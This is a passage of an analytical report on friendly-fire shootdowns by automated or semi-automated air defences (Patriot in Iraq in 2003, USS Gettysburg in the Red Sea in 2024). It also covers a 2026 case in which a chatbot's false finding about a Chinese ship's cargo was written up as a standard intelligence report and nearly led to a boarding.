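Vincennes could not launch its missiles until a sailor pressed a button and the captain turned a key. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army left much more of the work to the computer in Patriot, its main land-based air defence missile. Patriot batteries intercepted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. This report includes Patriot because it ran with more automation than the naval missile launches described so far, and because official investigators published part of their findings.

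A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van in which two soldiers follow tracks on screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The software labels each track by type, and it mislabeled both aircraft. It classed the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which coasts along a high arc after its engine burns out, and the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. An anti-radiation missile heading for a battery endangers the soldiers deciding whether to shoot it down.

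### Why the Army trusted automatic mode

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing harmless flies there, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates in lower, much busier airspace. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls early studies that found its firing logic "brittle", meaning it handled clear cases well and ambiguous ones badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

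The 1991 Gulf War changed this, because engaging ballistic missiles was too fast and complicated for people to do step by step. A miss could also be deadly. An Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in Patriot's software made its tracking inaccurate. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, specialists had already written a correction but had not treated it as urgent, because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

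The Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War confident in Patriot and its automatic mode, although Hawley heard of several near misses involving friendly aircraft. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that congressional auditors later credited Patriot with intercepting no more than four of 47 Scuds. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

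### The British Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend and was at about 5,500 metres when a Patriot missile hit it. The two men aboard, named in the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The software classified such missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles that existed worldwide, and the descending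 Tornado matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The crew queried the track by IFF and got no reply, because of failures in both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's IFF set had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground staff had tested its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes for it loaded. The software already treated a missing reply as one sign of a missile, so the silence gave the crew no independent evidence of a threat.

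The crew also could not easily ask anyone else about the track, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the track as friendly.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal says they had less than a minute and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley (2007) gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army had handled the human side of the system. The inquiry's figure is better supported because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. Hawley may have been counting only the last part of the engagement. The difference matters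 because the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change.

According to the British account, the crew decided to launch the missile based on a false label from the software. Neither the British summary nor the US announcement specifies the firing mode. If the battery was in automatic mode, the system launched the missile itself, and the crew had a minute to stop it.

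The two governments emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's IFF. The British inquiry agreed that an IFF reply would have prevented the launch, but it also listed Patriot's criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of air routes. The longer list is more useful because IFF sets will sometimes fail, and a defence that depends on all of them working will eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft.

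### The Navy F/A-18

Pilots soon came to fear the batteries. On 24 March one locked its radar on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery (Los Angeles Times, *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*). The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. A Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. White saw two missiles launch and tried to evade them, but they reached him in less than ten seconds.

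Hawley gives the fullest account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but the launchers on standby, so the system could choose a target but not fire. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

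Central Command published a summary of its own investigation in December 2004, 20 months after the shootdown. The table compares it with Hawley's account.

| Question | Central Command's summary, as reported by NBC News | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system detect? | White's aircraft, which two batteries misidentified as a missile | A false track caused by radio interference |
| What was the order? | To bring the battery to "launch status" | To bring the launchers to ready |
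| What was it for? | To launch quickly against an incoming missile | To prepare, without firing yet |
| Which mode was the battery in? | Not mentioned | Automatic, for ballistic missiles |
| Did anyone break procedure? | Yes, in obtaining launch status | Not mentioned |

The two accounts agree that an order changed the launchers' status and missiles then launched without a separate order to fire. This is what would happen in automatic mode. Other evidence also suggests automatic operation. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic". Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on the historian Benjamin Lambeth, reports that commanders barred crews from fully automatic operation after White's death.

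The claim that the director did not mean to fire is less certain. Hawley led the Army's later study of the human errors and had read the inquiry reports, but was not present and cites no document for what the director intended. Central Command's wording suggests that headquarters did want to launch. Hawley's accounts of the standby order also differ. *Patriot Wars* places the order after the first shootdown, but Hawley's 2011 *Armed Forces Journal* article, *Not by widgets alone*, dates the practice to after the second. The *Patriot Wars* version is probably right, since the summary confirms that the battery first had to be brought to launch status.

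The system therefore most likely fired automatically, without an order, when it killed White, because a track met its criteria. If the director meant "ready" as an instruction to shoot, then a person decided to fire, based on false information.

The picture was false in either case, but the cause is unclear. Hawley believes that there was no ballistic missile, and that the interceptor switched on its own seeker, looked for one and found White's aircraft. According to MIT Technology Review, Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested that batteries placed close together had picked up each other's radar signals and matched the resulting false targets to real aircraft. This would also explain why two batteries reported the same missile. Headquarters could reasonably have taken the second report as confirmation, but if the radars were interfering with each other, both reports had the same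 cause.

### Two wrong shots in eleven

US Patriot batteries made 11 engagements in the war, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. Ding counts 12 by including the F-16 incident, in which no Patriot fired. The shootdowns of friendly aircraft were rare relative to the number of coalition flights. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 flights in 30 days, so Patriot shot down about one in every 20,500.

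Both figures are correct, and they differ because of the base-rate problem described earlier for Phalanx. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged, so even a tiny error rate made friendly aircraft a large share of the targets it shot at. To keep wrong shots below 1% of the total with only nine real targets, Patriot could have hit no more than about one friendly aircraft in 450,000 flights, which would have required it to be more than 20 times as reliable as it was. The board made a similar point, estimating that the roughly 60 deployed batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

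A defender of the automatic mode could reply that it was still worth using. If a missed missile kills 28 people, as at Dhahran, and a wrong shot kills two, then under the earlier formula it is better to fire whenever the chance of a real attack is above 7%. Overall, 82% of Patriot's engagements were against real missiles.

That average combines two labels with different results. Of the ten engagements against tracks labelled as ballistic missiles, nine were correct. The only engagement against a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, but the inquiry's criticism of the criteria is good reason to think this label was much less reliable. According to Ding, testers had found before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. The Army could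 have kept automatic firing for ballistic missiles and required much stronger evidence for the anti-radiation label.

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, but identified three failings behind the losses. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The Army had also trained crews to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq they faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

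### Why a machine that is rarely wrong is hard to supervise

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the job itself was badly designed. Automation had turned operators into supervisors, and the Army had assumed that supervising would be easier.

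Hawley argues that supervising an automated system is harder than operating one by hand. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the cases that the software cannot handle. Those cases are rare, and people are bad at staying watchful when nothing happens for hours. Each correct result also gives the crew another reason to stop checking. Meanwhile they get less practice at judging tracks themselves, so when the software does make a mistake, they notice it late and have to work out the whole situation from the beginning. An operator who runs each engagement by hand already understands the situation. A supervisor therefore needs to know more than an operator does, including how the software reaches its conclusions.

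After 1991, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

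Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Army had encouraged it in Patriot crews. Hawley's 2007 review describes the prevailing culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The battery that hit the Tornado had engaged a real ballistic missile the day before, so its crew had just seen the system work.

The shootdowns are weaker evidence of the bias than they first appear. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did check its identity by IFF, and had little other information to challenge the label. A thoroughly sceptical crew might have fired too. Ding makes this objection, doubting that more experienced operators would have helped much with so little time and information. In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley is right, the director was trying to delay the shot and misunderstood or forgot what the mode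 would do, which is a different mistake from trusting a label too much. The bias shows more clearly in the Army's earlier decisions, when it wrote its training and procedures as if the software did not make such errors.

The cases also cannot show how strong the bias was, because nobody has published the number of false labels that crews rejected. Crews probably rejected many. One F-16 pilot complained that Patriots were "locking us up on a regular basis", and CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had accompanied a battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. Accepting two false labels would mean that crews were checking fairly well if they had rejected 50 others, but not at all if they had rejected none. To measure the bias, researchers would have to show similar crews the same tracks with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels, and compare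 how often each group fired.

Ding and Hawley both trace the problem to the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors settled the design early, and soldiers first tried it when it was too late to change much. They disagree about the extent to which better crews could make up for this. Hawley reported in 2007 that when the Army tested improved Patriot software after the war, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. But those crews were also poorly trained, so the test does not show whether the software or the training mattered more.

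### Changes after the shootdowns

The first change came after White's death, when the US Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, and the rule was therefore never tested against one. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

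The Army later replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby with a setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. With this setting, the order to bring the launchers to ready would not have been dangerous. The Army also tested a new command post modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought that two people in a van could run engagements safely. More staff help only if they have good information and somebody checks it. Vincennes had such a centre, with many more people in it, and they still misidentified an airliner.

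Trainers added incidents like those of 2003 to the courses and taught crews to question the software's labels. But by 2017 the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In Britain, the air force commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. With such a warning, the Tornado's crew would have known to use the procedures for flying without IFF, although the inquiry found the instructions for those procedures misleading.

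Investigators found no negligence by the crew who shot down the Tornado, and the Army disciplined none of them. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley does not record whether the Army issued the reprimand. The board's standard would also have been hard to meet, because White had less than ten seconds between seeing the interceptors and being hit, and the director would have had about that long to recognise the mistake and abort them. The published summaries of the two investigations do not mention any compensation for the families.

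## USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet that was about to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. About a minute and a half later, they fired a missile at a second Super Hornet but missed. They had targeted a third when someone shouted "abort". Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived.

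People decided to fire both missiles, based on a mistaken understanding of the situation. In Iraq, Patriot's software had misidentified friendly aircraft. On Gettysburg, the equipment mostly failed to identify the aircraft as friendly, and the crew misidentified them.

The Navy released its 152-page investigation, overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, on 4 December 2025 with many passages redacted. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* calls it the most heavily redacted of four reports on accidents during Truman's deployment. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), covers the shootdown in one paragraph, so most of the public detail comes from journalists who read the redacted version.

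Accounts differ even on the time of the launches. Air Force Times reports them at 23:25 and 23:26 UTC on 21 December, which was about 2:25 a.m. the next day in Yemen. Other accounts say shortly before 2 a.m. or around 3 a.m.

### A cruiser that had barely sailed with its group

Gettysburg coordinated air defence for Truman's strike group, the carrier and its escorts. American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025) notes that the cruiser was the first ship to come out of a controversial modernisation that took years. Gettysburg reached the Red Sea on 18 December and had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group.

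The Navy had planned a ten-day group exercise before the deployment but cut it to two days because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that there had been no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

Gettysburg's officers took no part in planning the group's first strike on Yemen, on the evening of 21 December. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence briefing, but it did not reach every unit, and the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it. Sailors in Gettysburg's combat information centre did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

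### The night of the shootdown

The Houthis responded to the strike sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he called his superiors to raise concerns. The strike group then spent several hours defending itself, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*. It shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and TWZ quotes an official who said there were reports of more drones in the air.

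Commanders eventually ordered the defending jets back to the carrier. Around the same time, a new watch took over in Gettysburg's combat information centre and a helicopter landed on the ship. The crew came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. At least three were still in the air, and the two that the crew later fired on were labelled "unknown".

The first Super Hornet was carrying fuel for other jets. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the jet's crew watched the cruiser launch an SM-2, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, and assumed it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected about three seconds before it hit, according to an unnamed source cited in The Maritime Executive.

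WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* reports that the two engagements were 92 seconds apart. The second crew had refueled from the first jet a little earlier and had just seen the explosion. The pilot switched on the afterburners, gripped the ejection handle and decided to wait one more second. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. A Super Hornet is about 60 feet long, so this is consistent with early press reports that the missile missed by 100 feet.

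Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. A military lawyer on the strike group's staff had already noticed that a supposed cruise missile now appeared as a friendly track. The battle watch captain, who supervised the fight for the admiral, still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

Most of that delay made no difference to the first two jets, because both missiles were in the air within 92 seconds. It did leave the third jet exposed, and that crew escaped because someone on Gettysburg shouted loudly enough. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators found the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot. TWZ adds that Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Some of the people who recognised the mistake evidently spoke up, but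 the staff officer with the authority to overrule the cruiser said nothing.

### How the crew lost track of the jets

Several systems can identify a returning jet, so it should be easy to recognise. The table lists what each system should have contributed. The last two rows come from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an early 2025 Station HYPO article by Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote the article before the Navy released its findings.

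| System | What it should provide | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16, a radio data network | Each aircraft automatically sends its position and identity | It had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening |
| IFF | A coded reply that marks the aircraft as friendly | It failed intermittently, showing old replies or leaving out encrypted ones |
| Gettysburg's main radar | A continuous track of each jet | The crew reduced its coverage for the helicopter landing until shortly before the shots |
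| E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft | A separate view from above | Its radar was giving trouble |
| Cooperative engagement network, which pools radar data from several ships and aircraft | Another record of which aircraft is which | It was out of action, and the ship had not reported this |
| Electronic warfare console | Recognition of an aircraft by its radar signals | An operator identified the jet, but the report got stuck in the computer |

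The helicopter landing hid the jets for a while, because a cruiser's crew switches off a large part of the radar during a landing so that the beam does not harm the helicopter. According to Eyer, an operator had received a valid IFF reply from the first jet before this happened. After the gap, the jet was no longer linked to that correct identification, and when the radar found it again, someone identified it as a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming enemy missile.

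The crew might have noticed the jet's speed, since a jet slowing to land usually flies at less than half the speed of an anti-ship cruise missile. But if the radar had only just regained the track, they had little earlier data to judge the speed by.

The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was not working, and nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were functioning. Fatigue may have made the faults harder to notice, since some of the sailors had been on watch for more than nine hours.

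### Why silence from several systems proved so little

How much a missing reply reveals depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. The following numbers are invented. Suppose an unknown track is equally likely to be a returning jet or a cruise missile. Let *q* be the chance that a friendly jet's identification does not appear on the display. A missile never identifies itself as a friend, so after silence the probability that the track is a missile is

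*1 / (1 + q)*

If IFF works 99 times in 100, *q* is 0.01 and a track that doesn't reply is 99% likely to be a missile. If the system loses half of all replies, that probability falls to 67%. The display would have been blank in either case, and Gettysburg's crew interpreted it as if IFF were working.

If Link 16 also loses half its identity messages, for unrelated reasons, both systems will miss the same jet a quarter of the time, and the probability that a contact neither system identifies is a missile rises to 80%. If one fault blocks both kinds of message, the probability stays at 67%. Eyer writes that reports from Link 16, IFF and the electronic warfare console all passed through the same part of the Aegis software, where all three sometimes got stuck.

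The belief that all the jets had landed was just as damaging. If the crew had known that IFF was losing half its replies, but had put the chance that the track was a jet at 1% instead of 50%, they would still have been more than 99% sure that it was a missile when no reply came. They would have had no evidence for this from a working sensor. They needed an accurate count of the aircraft still in the air, which people on the carrier could have given them.

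Even at 67%, the formula used earlier for Phalanx favours firing, because its threshold is only about 5% when a wrong shot would kill two aviators. But that formula compares firing with doing nothing, and the crew could also have asked the carrier whether it still had aircraft coming in. Asking would have taken seconds. A cruise missile covers about 3 km in ten seconds, so a crew cannot keep asking for long, but investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

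### Who decided to fire

The published accounts of the investigation do not give the ship's firing mode. But the released findings refer repeatedly to the captain's "decision to shoot" and "decision to engage", and the investigators judged whether that decision was reasonable. That judgement would make little sense if Aegis had fired in automatic mode without an order.

The third engagement also suggests semi-automatic mode, since the crew had selected the jet as a target but had not fired when somebody called "abort". This is weaker evidence, because people can also stop a system in automatic mode. The blacked-out passages may include the setting, but semi-automatic mode fits the public record best.

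The ship had one automatic safeguard. Eyer explains that the missile system sends an IFF challenge before every launch and will not fire at a track that returns a valid encrypted reply. The jets were equipped to reply, but Eyer believes the reply got stuck in the software. If so, the fault that had misled the crew also disabled the check meant to catch their mistake.

### The software defects

A Navy officer told reporters in December 2025 that the IFF defect existed "across the board", not only on Gettysburg, and that more than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. Another senior officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis since the shootdown. The repairs were still under way a year after it. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

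According to Business Insider, investigators found that early in the deployment, before the shootdown, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets Gettysburg work with other ships and aircraft. The affected functions included tracking, identification and weapons coordination.

Eyer makes the more serious accusation that the Navy's engineering command rushed the software to the ship with significant faults and did not disclose them. He also says the command had known since 2021 that electronic warfare reports could get stuck. The investigation later confirmed problems with IFF and Link 16 identity messages, which makes the technical part of his account more credible. His claim that engineers kept the faults from the crew still depends on unnamed sources.

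The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but the same article lists malfunctions in the cruiser's IFF and the Hawkeye's radar. The first claim can be right only in a narrow sense, perhaps that the missiles and launchers worked properly.

### The verdict and the hidden penalties

Investigators criticised people at many levels but put most of the blame on Hodges. They found that he had little awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". (TWZ prints "responsible", but Breaking Defense, Task & Purpose and The Aviationist all have "reasonable".) Investigators acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had limited his choices.

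Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025, after almost two years in command and ten months before the findings came out. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) announced that Captain John Lucas had "relieved" him. Navies use the word for routine handovers as well as dismissals, but some later accounts repeat it in a way that suggests Hodges was dismissed. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reported that officials had told Military.com he was leaving on schedule and under regular circumstances. When the Navy dismissed the captain of the carrier Truman that February, after the ship collided with a merchant vessel, it openly cited a loss of confidence in him.

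Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame when he signed off on the investigation. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. He added that an accurate assessment would have led people to question more and support the ships better.

The Navy blacked out the names of those it held responsible and any penalties. One senior officer told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaida bombed it in 2000, argued that the public and lawmakers need to know who was held accountable for the losses. Investigators concluded that details of the shootdown reached social media because the aircrew were angry that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat or holding anyone accountable.

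### Blaming the captain or the system

The case against Hodges does not depend on his having understood the software. His sailors had seen IFF fail repeatedly for weeks, so the crew had reason to distrust a missing reply even if nobody aboard knew the cause. He also knew that commanders had reassigned strike aircraft to defend the ships, because he had called to raise concerns about it, and those jets would have to come back. A rule requiring a call to the carrier before firing at an unknown track near its landing path might have saved both aircrews. According to Eyer, Gettysburg had also failed to report that its cooperative engagement network was down.

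Other ships' records support this view. If the IFF defect alone were enough to cause a shootdown, it should have caused others among the 30 or more warships in the fighting, but American Homefront Project describes the Gettysburg case as the first friendly fire incident in decades. Something about this ship, its crew or its preparation must have contributed too.

In Hodges's defence, a captain relies on displays and reports from his crew, and on this night the displays left out identifications that the equipment should have provided. As with Flight 655, some of the correct information existed on the ship but did not reach the person deciding. The Navy had sent Hodges to coordinate the group's air defence after two days of group exercises. Eyer says that the ship's training results would have counted as a failure in the 2000s, but that the Navy certified the ship anyway because it has too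 few cruisers to hold one back.

Eyer also warns that punishing one captain can spare everyone else from awkward questions. He overstates his case when he says the software faults made the engagement "inevitable", since he accepts that the crew might have avoided it by following their own procedures. He is more persuasive about the strike group's staff, who were under less pressure than the cruiser's crew and could have stopped the engagement by speaking up.

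Earlier in the same campaign, in February 2024, the German frigate Hessen mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the frigate's radar malfunctioned. On Gettysburg, by contrast, technical faults helped put the jets in danger. A human decision based on a false tactical picture is the most likely explanation for Hessen's mistake, but this is unconfirmed because the brief account does not give the firing mode or identify who gave the order. Hessen belonged to a different navy and had a different captain, so the judgement of Gettysburg's captain cannot be the whole reason that warships in the Red Sea fired at friendly aircraft.

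Both cases have merit because either a working system or a more careful crew would probably have prevented the shootdown. The missile system should have blocked the launch if it received a valid IFF reply, and if the reply was faulty, a call to the carrier could have corrected the identification. Hodges deserves blame for firing without that check, but replacing him did not fix the same defect on other ships. The $55 million went toward that defect, which no captain could have fixed.

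The Navy's secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether the people who supplied the software or certified the ship faced any consequences. The senior officer who refused to publish the penalties said the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved". Taken literally, that includes the people who used the equipment but not those who delivered it with faults.

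## AI in threat assessment: a false report on a Chinese ship in 2026, and war games

Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx fire according to rules that engineers and crews wrote. Militaries are now adding learned models to the earlier steps of an engagement, identifying an object and judging how dangerous it might be. In the public cases so far, these models give advice and people decide whether to fire. But bad advice can still be dangerous, and in spring 2026 a chatbot's false finding about a Chinese ship's cargo led US forces to prepare to board it. Evidence about how automated forces might act against each other in a crisis is weaker because most of it comes from war games.

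### Shipboard aids that rank threats

In May 2021 the Royal Navy tested two AI programs against live missiles during Formidable Shield, a multinational exercise off Scotland. Sailors used them aboard the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster. Startle monitors the aircraft and missiles around the ship and gives the crew alerts and recommendations. Sycoiea builds on this by identifying incoming missiles and recommending the best weapon against them. Together they help the crew identify threats, rank them and assign weapons.

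With both programs, a sailor reads the recommendation and a person gives any order to fire, as in semi-automatic mode. The navy said Sycoiea worked faster than even the most experienced operator, but did not give rates of false alarms or misses in its announcement. A missile exercise is a poor test for false alarms, because the crew know that missiles are coming and a program that flags too many things as threats will still look good. A quiet night with airliners and returning jets overhead would be a harder test.

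The US Navy has since tried arming uncrewed boats. In its Digital Talon exercise in October 2023, one fired small missiles at a target boat off the Arabian Peninsula. A human operator ashore made the decisions to engage.

A machine-learning aid might not have stopped USS Gettysburg from firing at the jets, because it would have received the same incomplete IFF and Link 16 data as the crew. It might have detected that the supposed missile was flying too slowly to be one, but probably only if its engineers had trained it on examples in which the identification systems failed.

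The US military already uses AI to find targets in land combat. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors. The United States has used it to pass dozens of potential Russian targets a day to Ukrainian forces, who decide whether to attack them.

General-purpose chatbots have spread further. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give AI tools to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, more than 1.3 million people used the department's platform, GenAI.mil, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a false finding in a formal report, 20 million prompts would produce 20 such reports.

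### The false report on a Chinese ship

While the United States was fighting Iran, its forces received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The fullest retelling of their article, The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, attributes the account to four people familiar with the episode.

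The table follows the claim from the chatbot to the planned boarding.

| Stage | What happened | What people could tell about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A Special Operations Command analyst gave a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, classified signals intelligence and public information | The analyst knew that a chatbot was doing the analysis |
| Finding | The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components | The analyst could still compare the answer with the manifest |
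| Report | The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report | The report looked like any other |
| Circulation | Military officials received the report and treated it as regular intelligence | They had no obvious sign that the main finding came from a chatbot |
| Preparation | Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off | The preparations made the claim look more credible but added no evidence |
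| Check | Officials examined the intelligence more closely just before the operation | They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the cargo was misidentified |

The second use of AI did the most to hide the error. Someone reading an answer in a chatbot's window has an obvious reason to doubt it. The standard format removed that reason, because readers associated the format with earlier reports that people had researched and written. Similarly, on USS Vincennes, a sailor put the label "F-14" on the large display, and others in the room could not see how weak the evidence for it was.

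It is not clear who caught the mistake. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", while The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* mention only officials. Officials halted the operation before anyone took action at sea, and the ship continued its voyage.

Nobody fired a weapon, so the case does not fit any of the three kinds of wrong launch. If the boarding had led to shooting, people would have decided to shoot based on false information. The chatbot did not order the operation, and people had several chances to check its finding.

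CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether the tool was GenAI.mil. According to TechRadar, nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst realised that the chatbot's interpretation was wrong. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the underlying intelligence, did not respond to CNN. The public account therefore depends on anonymous sources, although they gave specific details.

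One of those sources said the report "almost started a war". That is possible but hard to judge, since a boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing. China was furious, but the two countries did not fight. However, China's navy is much stronger now, and in 2026 the United States was already at war in the region. The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without a chatbot.

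### What the incident adds to the naval cases

Like a precautionary launch, the planned boarding was a response to a threat that nobody had confirmed. The main difference was the time available. Gettysburg's crew had seconds, but a cargo ship making 15 knots covers about 28 km in an hour, so US forces could have kept it under watch while analysts checked the manifest again. The error about the Chinese ship went uncorrected for so long because the people who received the report saw no need to check it, and more time would not have changed that.

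Such intelligence also affects what a warship's crew expect to see. American intelligence had told the crew of Vincennes that F-14s were operating from Bandar Abbas, and they interpreted an ambiguous aircraft with that in mind. A captain who has read that a nearby ship is carrying nuclear weapons components may likewise take a missed radio call or a sudden turn as a sign of hostile intent. A chatbot's error could then contribute to a launch even if the captain's ship had no AI aboard.

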